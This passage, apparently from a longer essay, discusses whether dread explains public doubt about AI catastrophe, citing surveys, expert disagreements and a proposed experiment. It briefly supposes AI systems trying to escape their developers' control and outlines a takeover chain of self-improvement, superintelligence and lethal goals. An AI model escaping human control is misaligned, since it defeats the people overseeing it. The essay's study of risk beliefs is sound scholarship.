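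*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a larger study, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, and stories about an identifiable victim did so more than statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The dread account predicts the opposite, but harm to one person is much less overwhelming than the end of humanity, and greater concern does not necessarily mean greater belief.

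### Whether anxious people are the doubters

If dread were a common cause of doubt, generally anxious people should be slightly more likely to be AI risk skeptics. The psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed people in June 2023 and found that those who were more neurotic and lonelier had less favorable views of AI's large-scale impact, according to their abstract, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, adds that most of the study's 402 participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world."

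In Guingrich and Graziano's study, anxious people were gloomier about AI, not more dismissive of its risks. But neurotic people are more likely to agree with any statement that begins "I worry", whether or not they think an AI takeover is probable. To separate worry from belief, the study would also have needed to ask participants how probable they thought a takeover was.

A master's thesis from Başkent University in Turkey, *The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety* (Ermut, 2024), found no significant relationship between people's attitudes to AI and their existential anxieties, a term that usually includes the fear of death. The thesis did not examine beliefs about AI catastrophe.

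None of these studies tests the dread account directly. To do that, researchers would have to change how frightening the danger is, keep the evidence for it the same, and see whether belief falls.

### An experiment that would test it

Campbell and Kay kept a climate forecast the same and varied the remedy. A similar experiment on AI could vary both how severe the harm would be and whether it could be prevented. Everyone would read the same report on AI systems that had tried to escape their developers' control. Half would then read that a successful escape would shut down the internet for a month, and the other half that it would lead to human extinction. Within each half, some would read that an international agreement could prevent an escape, and the rest that nothing could. Everyone would then estimate the chance of an escape in the next ten years if nobody tried to prevent it.

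All four groups get the same evidence about escape, so their estimates should match unless the consequences affect what people are willing to believe. Dread could cause a difference, but so could distrust, because readers may suspect that anyone who mentions extinction is exaggerating everything else. The agreement helps to separate the two explanations because it should make the danger easier to face but gives readers little reason to trust the report more. The invented numbers below show the pattern each explanation predicts.

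| Estimated chance of an escape | If dread causes doubt | If distrust causes doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Internet shutdown, agreement possible | 30% | 30% |
| Internet shutdown, nothing can be done | 30% | 30% |
| Extinction, agreement possible | 28% | 20% |
| Extinction, nothing can be done | 20% | 20% |

The experiment would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate dread pattern, in which the agreement changed the gap between extinction and shutdown by 0.2 standard deviations. That sample would be roughly the size of Jain's poll. Researchers should also ask how frightened people felt, because the experiment can't test the dread explanation if the report frightened nobody.

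Such an experiment would miss any effect that takes months to develop. A panel study could detect one, and researchers are better placed to run one on AI than on climate change, because many people have not yet formed a firm opinion about AI catastrophe.

### Doubt that rests on argument

A skeptic may simply have heard the case for catastrophe and found it weak. Someone who rejects human-caused warming disagrees with at least 90% of climate scientists, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement about extinction. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%, and a minority who gave far higher estimates raised the mean to 16.2%.

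A voter who thinks extinction unlikely therefore agrees with most of the researchers in that survey, and calling her a denier makes little sense. The claim that there is no danger at all is harder to defend, because even a 5% chance that everyone dies would be an emergency. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and researchers may give different answers now.

Individual experts disagree even more widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considers it effectively zero. The paper's survey of AI experts found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. They may be unconcerned because they don't know the arguments, or experts who were already worried may have been more likely to study safety.

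The two debates also concern different kinds of claim, because scientists can measure how much the planet has warmed and work out why, while an AI catastrophe hasn't happened and has no precedent. Forecasts of how bad climate change will become are more like forecasts of AI catastrophe. People who doubt those climate forecasts are called impact skeptics, and they may accept all the measurements of warming.

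The argument that AI will cause human extinction also has several steps, and a person can doubt any of them. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critique of two well-known predictions of doom, names three: AI improves itself explosively, becomes superintelligent, and turns out to have goals that are lethal to humans. Someone who thinks each step is 90% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of all three at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. At 50% per step, the chance is 12.5%, and at 30% it is less than 3%. Moderate disagreements about each step are enough to put one person's estimate near Yampolskiy's and another's near LeCun's, even if neither is afraid. These figures cover only one route to disaster, and a person who rejects all three steps could still worry that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon.

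Meindertsma notes that skeptics' arguments vary widely. Some think dangerous AI is far off, some think it will be safe by default, and some trust companies not to build it. He takes this variety as a sign of coping, but we would also expect it if people sincerely doubted different steps in the argument for AI risk.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used AI models to extract the reasoning of experts interviewed on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

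One comparison is between LeCun and Yampolskiy, who both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks countermeasures work only where people can recover from their mistakes, and they can't recover from extinction. Events could show that one of them is wrong about how gradually AI improves.

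Koçak and colleagues point out that people's stated reasons may differ from their private ones. A frightened person could adopt LeCun's argument because it is soothing, and the transcript would look the same as LeCun's. So the study can't rule out dread as a cause of doubt, but it does show that skeptics have arguments that someone would have to answer even if dread were the motive.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that superintelligence would overcome everything that slows change. Even if AI quickly discovered new drugs, for example, clinical trials would still take years unless people reformed them. This position is hard to describe as denial, because they consider AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure how close it is to automating AI research.

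Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. When AI agents wrote research papers in one of their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected them. If AI can't do open-ended research, it can't yet improve itself in the way many forecasts of explosive progress assume. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, so everyone could see if their view turned out to be wrong. They want society to build many defenses against AI's dangers, of which making AI systems safe is only one.

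The weak point of this position is that slow institutions mainly hold back people who follow the rules. A drug company has to wait for a clinical trial, but a criminal with an AI model does not, and neither would an AI that had escaped human control. Kapoor and colleagues' answer is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. Whether resilience would be enough against a system much more capable than its opponents is a question about technology and institutions, and fear of death has no bearing on the answer.

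Even so, this kind of argument has been called wishful thinking. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blogger who writes as oliviahelens suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting this too. That may well explain why some readers accepted it so readily. The blogger then goes through what look like the essay's mistakes, and only that part of the reply could show that the essay is wrong.

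### Motives for believing in doom

Skeptics make a similar charge in return. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng lists ways to benefit from fear. AI companies can use it to press for regulation that burdens their competitors. Founders can use it to attract investors, by implying that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot of money. Researchers who give mild warnings get attention and praise, so they give stronger ones, and then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the corporate version "doom trolling". According to Moneywise's *What's ‘doom trolling’*, he means that companies solemnly describe the harm their models will do while acting as if they cannot prevent it.

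Other critics look for the motive in culture or psychology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, traces the debate to 1990s science fiction in which superintelligent machines either eliminate humans or make them godlike. The psychologist Matthew Billet, who studies beliefs about the end of the world, told DW that people can tolerate distressing threats better if they think they have a personal role in the apocalypse and expect a utopia afterward. If that applies to AI, believing in the catastrophe might be more comforting than doubting it, contrary to the dread account.

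The evidence for these motives is no better than the evidence for dread. Billet was talking about apocalyptic beliefs in general, and the two campaigners on LessWrong differ in how well they fit his description. Ivanov finds working on AI safety "a lot of fun", while Meindertsma finds it so painful that he sometimes has to hide from the subject to function.

In response to the charge that people warn about AI for profit, PauseAI says that many of the scientists who warn about it have nothing to gain, and that AI companies said almost nothing about the risk before May 2023. The second point is outdated, because the companies have said a lot about the risk since then. But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. The charge also fits Bengio poorly, because accepting the danger meant accepting that his own work might have contributed to it.

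Ng concedes that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about what a policy would do. Meindertsma and Ivanov acknowledge that some skeptics have strong arguments, that people who expect doom also have delusions and unhealthy ways of coping, and that such problems are easier to see in the other camp.
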